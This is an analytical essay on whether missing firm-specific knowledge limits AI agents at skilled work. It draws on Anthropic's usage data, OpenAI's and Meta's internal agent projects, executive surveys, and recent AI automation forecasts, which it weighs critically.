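Anthropic analyzed a million transcripts from August 2025 for the September edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The transcripts came from businesses that had built Claude into their own software. In 77 percent of them, the business handed Claude a task instead of working through it with Claude. Among users of the chat app, the split was nearly even. A business that delegates a task has to put whatever Claude needs to know about the firm in the request, or give Claude a way to look it up.

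Anthropic matched the transcripts to about 2,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's catalog of occupations. For each task it compared the average length of the input (instructions, files and data) with that of Claude's output. Tasks with 1 percent longer inputs had 0.38 percent longer outputs on average. Anthropic treated long outputs as a sign of complex work. Customers pay for every token, so it assumed they send no more context than a task needs. It concluded that complex tasks require disproportionately more context, and that access to information may limit sophisticated uses of AI more than the models' abilities do.

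In the report's examples, Claude may have to explore a whole codebase to restructure part of a program, but the code is all in one place. To write a sales strategy for an important customer, it may also need knowledge that the account executives have never written down.

The data do not support the word "disproportionately." On average, a task with twice the output has an input about 70 percent longer, which is less than proportional. This estimate uses the slope for predicting input from output, which is 0.294/0.382, or 0.77. The 0.38 figure seems to imply that a task with twice the output needs about six times the input, but it is the slope for predicting output from input. Because input length accounts for only 29 percent of the variation in output length, inverting that slope gives a poor estimate of the input that goes with a given output.

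Input length also mixes local knowledge with the material Claude is working on. A firm that has Claude translate a 50-page public report sends a long input and gets a long output, but Claude needs to know almost nothing about the firm. Ruth's month-end at the furniture importer might need only one sentence about the mezzanine. That sentence would barely change the token count, but the stock figure would be wrong without it.

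The transcripts also cover only tasks that businesses managed to give Claude. If a firm never asked Claude for the sales strategy because nobody could write down what the account executives knew, that task is missing from the data. Anthropic lists missing internal data as one possible reason some tasks are rare, along with reasoning too hard for the model and the need for regulatory approval, but a count of requests cannot show which reason applied.

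In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that businesses' use was still mostly automated. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) adds that work with a higher estimated value uses more tokens. Neither result separates tokens spent on explaining the firm from tokens used for other reasons. Anthropic could test for this by following one customer's requests for the same task across model versions. If pooled retraining were supplying what the customer used to explain, the explanations should get shorter with no loss in the quality of the work.

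### OpenAI's data agent

The importer's finance director got 41 renewals instead of 33 because the assistant did not know how the firm defines a renewal. OpenAI's staff have similar trouble with the company's roughly 70,000 datasets. One complained that many tables look alike, and that some include logged-out users while others don't. In *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) describe the GPT-5.2 agent their team built to answer colleagues' questions about this data.

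The agent gets company knowledge from six sources, which Xu and colleagues call layers:

- the structure of the tables, and past queries, which show how analysts combine them
- descriptions by staff who know what a table means and where it misleads
- the code that produces each table, which OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads to find out, for instance, whether the table covers only some of ChatGPT's traffic
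- messages and documents that record launches, code names and official definitions
- corrections saved from earlier conversations
- live queries, for when the stored information is missing or out of date

A daily job combines the first three into one description of each table, and the agent retrieves the descriptions relevant to each question. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, Codex also works out who owns a table and which others resemble it.

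The saved corrections help most with knowledge that nobody had written down. In one case the agent could not select the users in a particular experiment because doing so required matching an exact piece of text defined elsewhere in the company's systems. Once someone corrected it, the agent could save the correction. It asks before saving, and the user can keep a correction private or share it with everyone. A shared correction can help thousands of colleagues, so OpenAI is pooling experience within one firm, as the company in the support-desk study did. Private corrections limit interference when two teams use a word differently.

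In one example, Xu and colleagues asked the agent how many logged-in people used ChatGPT's image generator each day. Without memory, the agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With memory, it finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds, at least 16 times as fast, because it already had information on which tables to use. The agent's builders chose this one question, and the published comparison covers time but not accuracy, so it does not rule out a fast answer from the wrong table.

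To measure the agent's accuracy, OpenAI's team wrote questions about important metrics, each paired with a query that gives the right answer. It runs these tests continuously to catch any decline. The post includes no scores, so readers cannot check the team's claim that the agent keeps improving.

Few organizations are better placed than OpenAI to train a model on their own data, yet the post describes no such training. Local knowledge is kept outside the weights, in documents, notes and descriptions, as in the comparisons where a model given the right page beat one trained on it. The general ability to write queries and notice a suspicious result came with GPT-5.2. The team also found that very detailed instructions made answers worse, because questions that look alike differ in their details. The model did better when told the goal and left to choose the steps.

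### Meta's undocumented rules

Meta (2026) describes a similar effort for programmers. Its engineers had used coding agents on a data-processing system with more than 4,100 files in three programming languages. The agents' changes often ran but were subtly wrong. For example, two modes of the system use different field names for the same operation, and swapping them produces wrong output with no error message. Dozens of values marked "deprecated" must stay in the code because older data depends on them. The developers in METR's study had complained about similar gaps in the AI's knowledge.

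Meta had more than 50 AI agents, each with its own role, read every file and answer five questions about each part of the system, including what usually breaks and what was buried in the code comments. Other agents wrote the answers into 59 short files, criticized them and corrected them. Each file is about 1,000 tokens long and lists a few commands, the three to five files that matter, the hidden rules and where to look next. An agent loads a file only when it is relevant. Automated jobs recheck the files every few weeks, since Meta considers outdated guidance worse than none. (Meta says that all 59 together take up less than 0.1 percent of a modern context window. At 1,000 tokens each they would fill about 6 percent of a million-token window, so the figure seems to describe a single file.)

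Meta's agents found more than 50 hidden rules by reading files. This suggests that most of the knowledge Meta says had existed only in engineers' heads could also be inferred from the code, though nobody had stated it. The project is therefore good evidence that AI can collect one large class of undocumented knowledge without interviewing anyone. It provides no evidence about knowledge that leaves no trace in the files, such as why the team rejected another design.

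In tests on six tasks, agents with the new files used about 40 percent fewer tool calls and tokens. Getting guidance on complicated procedures now takes about 30 minutes instead of about two days of research and conversations with engineers, though Meta doesn't say how many such cases it timed. AI critics scored the quality of the files, and the score rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5. Meta's original problem was that agents made wrong changes, but it doesn't report how many changes were right before and after.

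Meta's result differs from academic research in which AI-written instruction files lowered success rates. Meta attributes the difference to the researchers' use of famous open-source projects, which models already know from training, whereas its own code is private. That may be right, but Gloaguen and colleagues also found no benefit from AI-written files in little-known projects. Meta's files differ in other ways that may matter as much, such as loading only when needed and going through three rounds of criticism. An experiment on Meta's own tasks, scored by whether engineers accepted the changes, would answer the question better than comparing famous and private code.

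### What the success stories leave out

Engineers rarely write at length about an agent their colleagues stopped using, so published cases overstate how well such projects usually go. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, reports on companies that changed course, including Adobe, Salesforce, Kyndryl and the mining company Freeport-McMoRan. They found that agents are worthwhile when a company deploys fewer of them for narrower purposes, measures outcomes strictly and lets business teams redesign the work from scratch.

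Local knowledge is easier to handle when an agent does one narrow task. An agent that only matches invoices to purchase orders needs the firm's rules for that task, which somebody could write down in an afternoon. Success at such a task does not show that an agent could take over a whole job like Ruth's, where the rules come from every part of the business.

The OECD interviewed 25 organizations for a report by Hickok, Iida and colleagues. According to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none had given agents unlimited autonomy. They usually fixed the range of tasks in advance and required a person's approval for anything irreversible, such as a payment or the deletion of data. Requiring approval lets someone with local knowledge stop a mistake, but a firm would want it as protection against fraud or hacking even if its agents knew every local rule, so the practice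 doesn't show that they lack such knowledge. The sample is also unusual, since only 25 of the 74 organizations approached agreed to take part, and nine of those were Japanese.

### AI developers' own code

Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code that Anthropic's staff contributed in September 2026, according to a securities filing the company made that October. In a heavily redacted November assessment, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research was probably the main reason.

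These figures can be read as evidence that local knowledge was no barrier. Anthropic's private code must have its own conventions, as any large codebase does, and Claude starts each session without the months of experience a new engineer builds up. If every local habit needed its own training pipeline, as Patel feared with the biologist's slides, engineers would still be typing most of the code themselves. They evidently find it easier to tell Claude what it needs to know, or let it find out, than to write the code.

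The share of code Claude writes doesn't measure how much of the knowledge behind that code came from Claude. Suppose an engineer asks Claude for a change and adds that it belongs in the billing module, that an old field must stay, and that another team has to approve it. Claude may write all 200 lines and be credited with all of them, even though the change might have failed review without those remarks. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review, and local knowledge enters at both of those points. METR's estimate has a similar limit, because someone who specifies a task well has already written down much of what a newcomer would have had to ask about.

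The other reading is that AI developers overcame the barrier with advantages that most firms lack. Their staff are expert users of the models, they can arrange their code and tests to suit AI, and they can train on their own records without anyone else's permission. OpenAI's experience supports part of this. In ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, Emma Tang, who runs OpenAI's data platform, explains that the agent's design could be simple because the data systems beneath it were already strong. Her team also used Codex to help move 90,000 tables and 600 petabytes of data between cloud providers in two months.

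The evidence suggests that these agents depended more on unusual conditions than on unusual effort. Two engineers built an agent that 4,000 people use, and Meta describes its 50-agent operation as a single session. Both companies could do this with little effort because they already had years of queries, code and messages on file for an AI to read. The furniture importer could buy the same software from a supplier that builds it once for all its customers, but it would still lack those files.

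The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth, though the first has some merit. Most of the code at a leading AI company no longer needs a person to write it, despite the company's peculiarities. That doesn't show how far the people who direct the work could step back, which Anthropic could investigate with its own records. It could compare engineers in their first month with engineers of equal general skill who have been there for years, all using Claude. If reviewers accepted the newcomers' changes as often as the veterans', Claude would be supplying the local knowledge or making it unnecessary. A large gap would mean that the veterans were still supplying it.

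Even a favorable result would come from work with the richest written records. Anthropic's Economic Index singles out software as a field where the necessary context is in one place, unlike a sales team's knowledge of its customers.

### What executives say

Surveys cover far more companies than case reports do, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Deloitte found that 15 percent of companies had successfully scaled systems of several agents, according to CIO Dive, whereas a McKinsey survey described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) asked whether organizations were scaling agents at all. Genpact, an outsourcing and technology company, surveyed 2,005 executives (Mills, *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*). MIT Technology Review Insights surveyed 300 IT and data executives, also according to CIO Dive.

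| Survey | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review Insights | Companies deploying agents widely | 10% |
| Deloitte | Companies that have scaled systems of several agents | 15% |
| McKinsey, revenue up to $1 billion | Respondents whose organization is scaling agents | 22% |
| McKinsey, revenue over $1 billion | Respondents whose organization is scaling agents | 40% |
| Genpact | Executives reporting agents in production | 79% |

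A company with one agent checking invoices could count toward Genpact's 79 percent but not toward the 10 percent. None of these figures measures the share of agent projects that reach production, which would require counting the abandoned ones. In the closest result, also from Genpact, executives estimated that on average 49 percent of the AI initiatives they had funded in the past two years had delivered the value they expected. However, an initiative can reach production without delivering that value.

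The MIT Technology Review Insights report gives poor access to data as the cause. The executives said AI could reach an average of 45 percent of their company's data. IDM's *Dark Data Emerges as Agentic AI Bottleneck* gives lower figures for healthcare (40 percent) and financial services (33 percent), and says that 51 percent of the executives trusted the accuracy and relevance of their agents' output. Most of the companies had annual revenue of at least $500 million, so the results are weak evidence about firms the size of Ruth's.

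Google Cloud, which sells systems for storing and analyzing company data, sponsored the report *Scaling AI Agents with Trustworthy Data*. Celigo, which sells software for connecting business systems, sponsored another survey by the same publisher, of 500 senior IT leaders. According to Celigo's *New research from MIT Technology Review Insights*, that survey's report concludes that success with AI depends on integration and governance. Results that favor a sponsor's product can arise without the sponsor altering any answers, because whoever chooses the subject and the list of obstacles largely decides which obstacle comes first.

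The 45 percent figure also measures access to data, not local knowledge. The unreachable 55 percent could be mostly old backups that no worker opens, or it could include the contracts an agent needs every day. Banks may restrict access on purpose. Opening up all the data would give an agent the footnote about renewals, but not the mezzanine rule, which isn't in anyone's data.

In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, more than 500 technical leaders surveyed in late 2025 named other obstacles: integration with existing systems (46 percent), data quality (42 percent) and change management (39 percent). Executives in Genpact's survey most often cited difficulty using the time that AI had saved (also 46 percent), which arises only after the agent has done its job. A firm could automate eight of Ruth's ten month-end hours and gain nothing if she spent the saved hours waiting for the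 warehouse.

McKinsey's results by company size are more suggestive. The share of respondents at large organizations who reported scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share at smaller ones stayed at 22 percent. Large firms have more of the written records that made agents easy to build at OpenAI and Meta, but they also have bigger budgets and more repetitive work to automate. The survey can't separate these possible causes.

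Atlassian's *Want more confidence in AI?* comes closest to addressing the local knowledge that pooled retraining cannot capture. It surveyed knowledge workers, who see an agent's mistakes more directly than executives do. Only 12 percent said their AI understood the company as well as a senior employee does, and another 45 percent said it understood the company no better than a brand-new hire. Although 77 percent thought it important for AI to know their company's institutional knowledge thoroughly, only 21 percent believed theirs did.

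If those impressions are accurate, most deployed AI still lacks the knowledge that Patel said it would lack. But Atlassian sells software for storing a company's plans and documents, so it gains if customers believe that their AI needs more context. Workers' impressions can also be badly wrong, as developers' impressions of their own speed were in METR's study. And the respondents were rating whatever AI their employer had given them, which may have had no access to company files, so their ratings are weak evidence of what an AI with that access could learn.

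### No month-by-month record

An employer deciding whether to replace Ruth would want to know how an agent's work changes from its first month to its sixth. None of the companies or survey firms above has published such a measurement, although OpenAI already has the right kind of test questions for its data agent.

OpenAI could measure how much its agent gains from each month's experience by saving a copy of the agent's stored corrections every month. After six months, it could have analysts who had not seen the corrections write one set of new questions, then run the same model on them with each saved copy and with none. If accuracy climbed for two months and then stopped at 85 percent, say, the team could sort the remaining failures into questions the agent could have answered by looking harder, questions that needed a correction nobody had made, and questions on which the analysts disagreed.

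Such a test would measure only what staff had taught the agent. Users don't correct wrong answers they fail to notice, so the agent would learn least about the subjects its users know least about. At a company with 4,000 users, somebody will probably notice an error eventually. At the importer, Ruth may be the only person who would notice that the stock figure is wrong.

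## What forecasters conclude about the automation of skilled work

Nobody has published a month-by-month record of an agent adapting to a firm, so forecasters have to guess how much that adaptation affects when AI will take over skilled work. Dwarkesh Patel has given it more weight than most forecasters have. In November 2026 he moved his forecast much earlier, but he kept the argument that had made him cautious.

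### Patel's forecast and its revision

In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, meaning learning that continues after a model enters use. He thought it would be real progress, but that matching people at it would take "another 5 to 10 years" (late 2030 to late 2035). He compared it to OpenAI's GPT-3, which showed in 2020 how much a model could learn from examples in its context window, an ability developers were still improving five years later.

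He also suggested that the gains from deployment might follow a power law in the number of copies, with each tenfold increase bringing the same proportional improvement. In the statistical model of pooling, the error from sampling too few firms shrinks this way, but the error from real differences between firms does not.

Some people who expected AGI within five years had told Patel that labs could build automated AI researchers first and let them solve learning. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also thought the labs' spending counted against the idea. They were paying for training tasks in slide-making and spreadsheets, which an AI researcher hardly needs, so he inferred that they expected their models to keep learning poorly at work.

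Eleven months later, progress in mathematics persuaded Patel to accept the idea he had dismissed. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. It still showed little sign that it could ask deep questions of its own. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and breadth of knowledge, and that AIs will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He expects these AIs to compress so much progress into one year that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

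The latest date in Patel's new forecast is therefore about the earliest date in his old one. Yet when he answered objections later that month, he repeated that models' weak learning limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs, and said models are still worse than people at almost everything. He changed his mind about how soon someone will fix that weakness, so his revision is not evidence that jobs need less local knowledge than he thought.

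### Replies to Patel

In a reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that something other than learning on the job limits AI at most useful tasks. Software agents at that time could not match a person given three hours, which he blamed on their poor work as agents and general confusion. He thought simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcasting tasks, but that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy product. He agreed that AIs were worse than people at checking their own work and at learning from few examples, but thought these were shrinking differences of degree.

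The point about software has since become weaker. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached an 80 percent success rate in May 2026 on tasks that take an expert about three hours. As general weaknesses like these disappear, missing local knowledge should account for a growing share of the remaining failures, though that share could still be small.

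The point about podcasting is untested. IBM's work on private code showed that fine-tuning is good at teaching format and habits, so a fine-tuned model might well tidy transcripts to Patel's taste. But choosing clips depends on what one audience likes, and a single channel provides few examples of that.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued in a reply to Patel's December essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that critics should look at the collective of copies rather than the single agent. He said the collective could learn from its own records and from customers that it was bad at a skill, build training tasks for that skill with the equivalent of thousands of engineers, and retrain. It might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but it would have tens of thousands of copies gathering it.

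The arithmetic supports Kokotajlo's argument for general skills. If 20,000 copies of an AI each gather experience at a person's pace, together they collect about a thousand person-years in 18 days. He made an exception for skills such as winning a war, because the copies cannot be sent into "1000 different wars".

The exception covers much more than war. Ruth, the accountant at the furniture importer, learned about the mezzanine by getting two month-ends wrong. A system that needed a thousand times as much experience would need 2,000 month-ends at the same firm, which would take 167 years. Copies at other importers would process many month-ends, but none involving this mezzanine.

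Kokotajlo's other reply fits Ruth's case better. He thought enough varied training might produce agents that can work out new situations as they go, writing notes to themselves. A copy of such an agent would need to be told about the mezzanine only once. Pooled retraining would give it the general ability to learn a workplace, and its context window and notes would hold what it learned there.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in early 2026 that a large context window may replace months of learning on the job. A rough calculation makes this plausible for written knowledge. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Six months at the importer is about 1,000 working hours, so the window is big enough if Ruth learned something she needed to keep in no more than one hour in twenty. The window also has to contain what she learned in those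 hours, and it won't include a remark made in the warehouse unless somebody writes it down.

The models of 2025 also often ignored or misapplied rules in texts that fitted easily into the context window, so length isn't the only limit. In the experiment on sequences of related jobs, however, keeping the full history did at least as well as any dedicated memory system, which supports Amodei's view.

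### What happens if part of a job still needs a person

Suppose a share s of a worker's hours goes to tasks that need a person with local knowledge, and AI cuts the time the worker spends on everything else by a factor of k. Output per person then rises by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

This factor stays below 1/s however large k becomes. If 20 percent of the work needs the person, output per person rises at most fivefold, and at 5 percent it rises at most twentyfold.

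| Share that needs local knowledge | Other work 10 times as fast | Other work 100 times as fast | Other work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Local knowledge matters more as AI improves at everything else. Cutting the share of work that depends on local knowledge from 20 to 5 percent nearly doubles output if the other work goes ten times as fast, and quadruples it if the other work takes no time.

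The calculation assumes that the firm cannot reassign the local share or redesign the work to shrink it, but often it can. Two of the ten hours in Ruth's month-end depend on local knowledge. Suppose she spends half an hour of that finding out what the warehouse manager left out of his count. Adding a line to the count form where he lists uncounted areas would save that time and raise the ceiling from fivefold to 6.7-fold. If the auditors also agreed to move trade fair freight out of account 7310, and that saved another half hour, the ceiling would be tenfold. Neither change requires an AI to learn anything about the firm. The importer has little reason to make these changes while Ruth copes, but it will have much more when those two hours are the only ones it still pays for.

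The calculation can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that Ruth has enough work to fill the time she saves. She could do five month-ends in the time one used to take, but the importer has only one a month, and she would lack the local knowledge to do the work at four others. The firm would still need an accountant, but for two hours instead of ten. In a department of five, one person could take over everyone's local work only after learning what the other four know. Local knowledge can therefore keep a person at each workplace even when the work that requires it takes little time.

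### The forecasts as they stand

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have revised their forecasts several times this year. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave only slightly earlier dates.

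The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

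METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the forecasters most. They read it as implying that AI now makes the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive August model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 percent.

The forecasters extrapolate measurements taken inside AI companies, such as the speedup that staff report and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles. None of the methods they list includes a quantity for the local knowledge that a copy of an AI must learn at each new workplace. In August the project had also considered using AI companies' revenue, which would reflect local knowledge indirectly because customers pay less for an AI that can't do their work, but it preferred to use the speedup in coding.

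The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, between April 20 and May 11. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median chance was 25 percent for before 2039 and 50 percent for before 2050. Multiplying these by 80 percent gives overall chances of roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

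This definition implicitly covers local knowledge, because it compares the AI with a professional doing the job at a real employer. But the AI can fail a tenth of the tasks and still meet the definition. If those tasks depended on knowledge of the firm and took a tenth of the worker's time, the panel could declare AGI when output per person was at most ten times its old level. Panelists may have mentioned local knowledge when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the survey doesn't report their answers.

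*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a recorded conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil doubts that AI researchers with a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed amount of real data could keep improving AI for long. Local knowledge is a form of real data, since more computing power won't reveal what the warehouse manager means by "finished", but Erdil didn't make that argument.

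| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | 10–20% before 2029 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
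| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI as the institute defines it | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| AI experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as the institute defines it | Median 2050, if it happens this century |

The milestones differ, and the panel answered before METR's November assessment and the autumn's results in mathematics. Panels like this have also tended to underestimate progress. The institute says in its undated summary *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that domain experts and superforecasters did so on three benchmarks it had studied. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

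That record is a good reason to expect general ability to arrive sooner than the panel's median forecasts. It is weaker evidence about jobs like Ruth's, because most benchmarks include all the information the AI needs. Patel noted in December 2025 that models were becoming impressive as fast as optimists had predicted, but that their usefulness was growing only at the slower pace pessimists had expected.

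A different weakness of the November forecasts is that one assessment of one company changed them so much. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI's help does. He also doubts the speedups that staff report. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models.

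The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier models, which Tadepalli converts into a speedup of about 1.3 times. But the question compared frontier models with the older GPT-5.2. The speedup over having no AI must be larger, so comparing 1.3 with the sevenfold figure is not quite fair.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the project's revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

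### Why AI research may go first

People who disagree about dates often agree that AI will automate AI research before it automates most office work. Greenblatt expected full automation of AI research before AIs could match the best people at learning on the job from few examples. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large AI training runs. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models very different in kind.

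One reason is that AI research has direct measures of progress, which Ruth's month-ends lack. When a model learns to predict text, a researcher can test thousands of changes by measuring the model's error on text it has not seen. Patel proposes other measures, such as how quickly a model masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

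Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the work is defining a measure that a model cannot cheat. Patel answered that a real improvement in how models learn shows up on many measures at once. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images.

He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared datasets and model designs published between 2019 and 2026. Data explained more of the progress in pretraining than design did, and most of the gains in data came from better filtering and machine-written text. AI researchers can do both without expertise in any other field. This is a good answer for general ability, but it doesn't help the importer, because no method of filtering public text will uncover a fact that the text never contained.

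The cost of collecting local knowledge also favors AI developers. Suppose it costs $50,000 to record what an AI needs to know about one workplace. A developer with 1,000 researchers pays $50 per researcher, while an importer with three accounts staff pays about $16,700 per employee. The developer benefits again when its better model helps improve the next one. Most of the cost is people's time, so the importer's disadvantage would shrink if AI agents did the collecting, as they did at Meta.

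These advantages make it likely that local knowledge delays the automation of office work more than that of AI research. They don't show that AI developers have stopped depending on local knowledge, and the forecasters' milestones can be reached without that. Suppose a company's engineers produce 1 unit of software without AI, AI alone produces 1.5, and the two together produce 5. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so it has reached the Automated Coder milestone. The engineers still more than triple what the company gets from AI alone, possibly because of what they know about its code.

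### How long the delay would last

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027 and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which implies they think it quite likely that the second will follow the first within months. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment contains no evidence about the step from automating AI research to automating other work. He says people with later forecasts usually expect the delay at this step, because AI companies would have to collect data in fields other than their own. He finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't settled on a view.

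If local knowledge causes the delay, having more workplaces need not lengthen it much, because copies of an AI can learn at many firms at once. If one copy needs eight weeks to learn a firm's ways, a million copies could learn the ways of a million firms in the same eight weeks, given enough computing power. Star analysts who moved between equal banks took about two years to recover their performance. Even if copies learned that slowly, the total delay would be about two years if everything else were ready.

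A copy can't learn some things quickly. The importer closes its accounts once a year, so a copy might work there for eleven months before it meets a rule that applies only at closing, unless the rule appears in old records or Ruth thinks to mention it. Firms will also start using AI at different times, and some will refuse.

In December 2025, Patel borrowed an argument from the writer Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy almost at once, so a true AGI would too. New employees learn a firm's ways, usually within months or a few years. An AI that learned as well as they do would take no longer, since it reads much faster. The length of the delay therefore depends mostly on when AI learns as well as a capable new employee, and less on how much local knowledge each job involves. Kokotajlo told Patel that data inefficiency and similar limits will "melt away relatively quickly"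 once AI does the research. Erdil thinks the rapid acceleration needed for this is much less likely than Kokotajlo does.

Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, takes a third position in *What will be left for us to work on?* He thinks people should take seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The arithmetic of partial automation supports him as long as the share of work that depends on local knowledge stays well above zero. It would stop supporting him if agents could learn each workplace for themselves.

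### What should change forecasters' minds

Rising benchmark scores will do little to settle the question, because both sides already expect them. Measuring the local share at ordinary firms would be more useful. If AI companies hand most of their research to AI in 2027, but their customers' staff spend as many hours explaining tasks to AI and correcting its work as they did in 2026, Lifland and colleagues should move toward a longer gap, because the step after the superhuman researcher would have proved harder than they assumed. If those hours fall with each new model and the work stays as good, the gap should be short.

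The institute's panel should move its forecasts earlier if, at firms that keep few written records, AI copies with access to the firm's files come to match experienced staff within weeks and without their help. Success at software companies alone would be much weaker evidence, because much of their work is already written down.

Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games store, and Patel treats the speed of mastering an unfamiliar game as a measure of general progress. Learning a new game resembles a first week at work because the player has to discover the rules by acting. If AI needs about as many hours of play as a person, it will have mostly overcome the weakness Patel describes. If it needs thousands of attempts, it could beat every game on Steam and still struggle at the importer, because it can restart a game after losing but can't restart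 a month-end after a mistake.

Patel could also test Greenblatt's reply on his own show. He could fine-tune a current model on a few hundred clips his editors have chosen, have it and an editor each pick clips from new episodes, and post both sets without saying which is which. If the model's clips held the audience's attention as well as the editor's, simple fine-tuning would have been enough for the job that started the argument.
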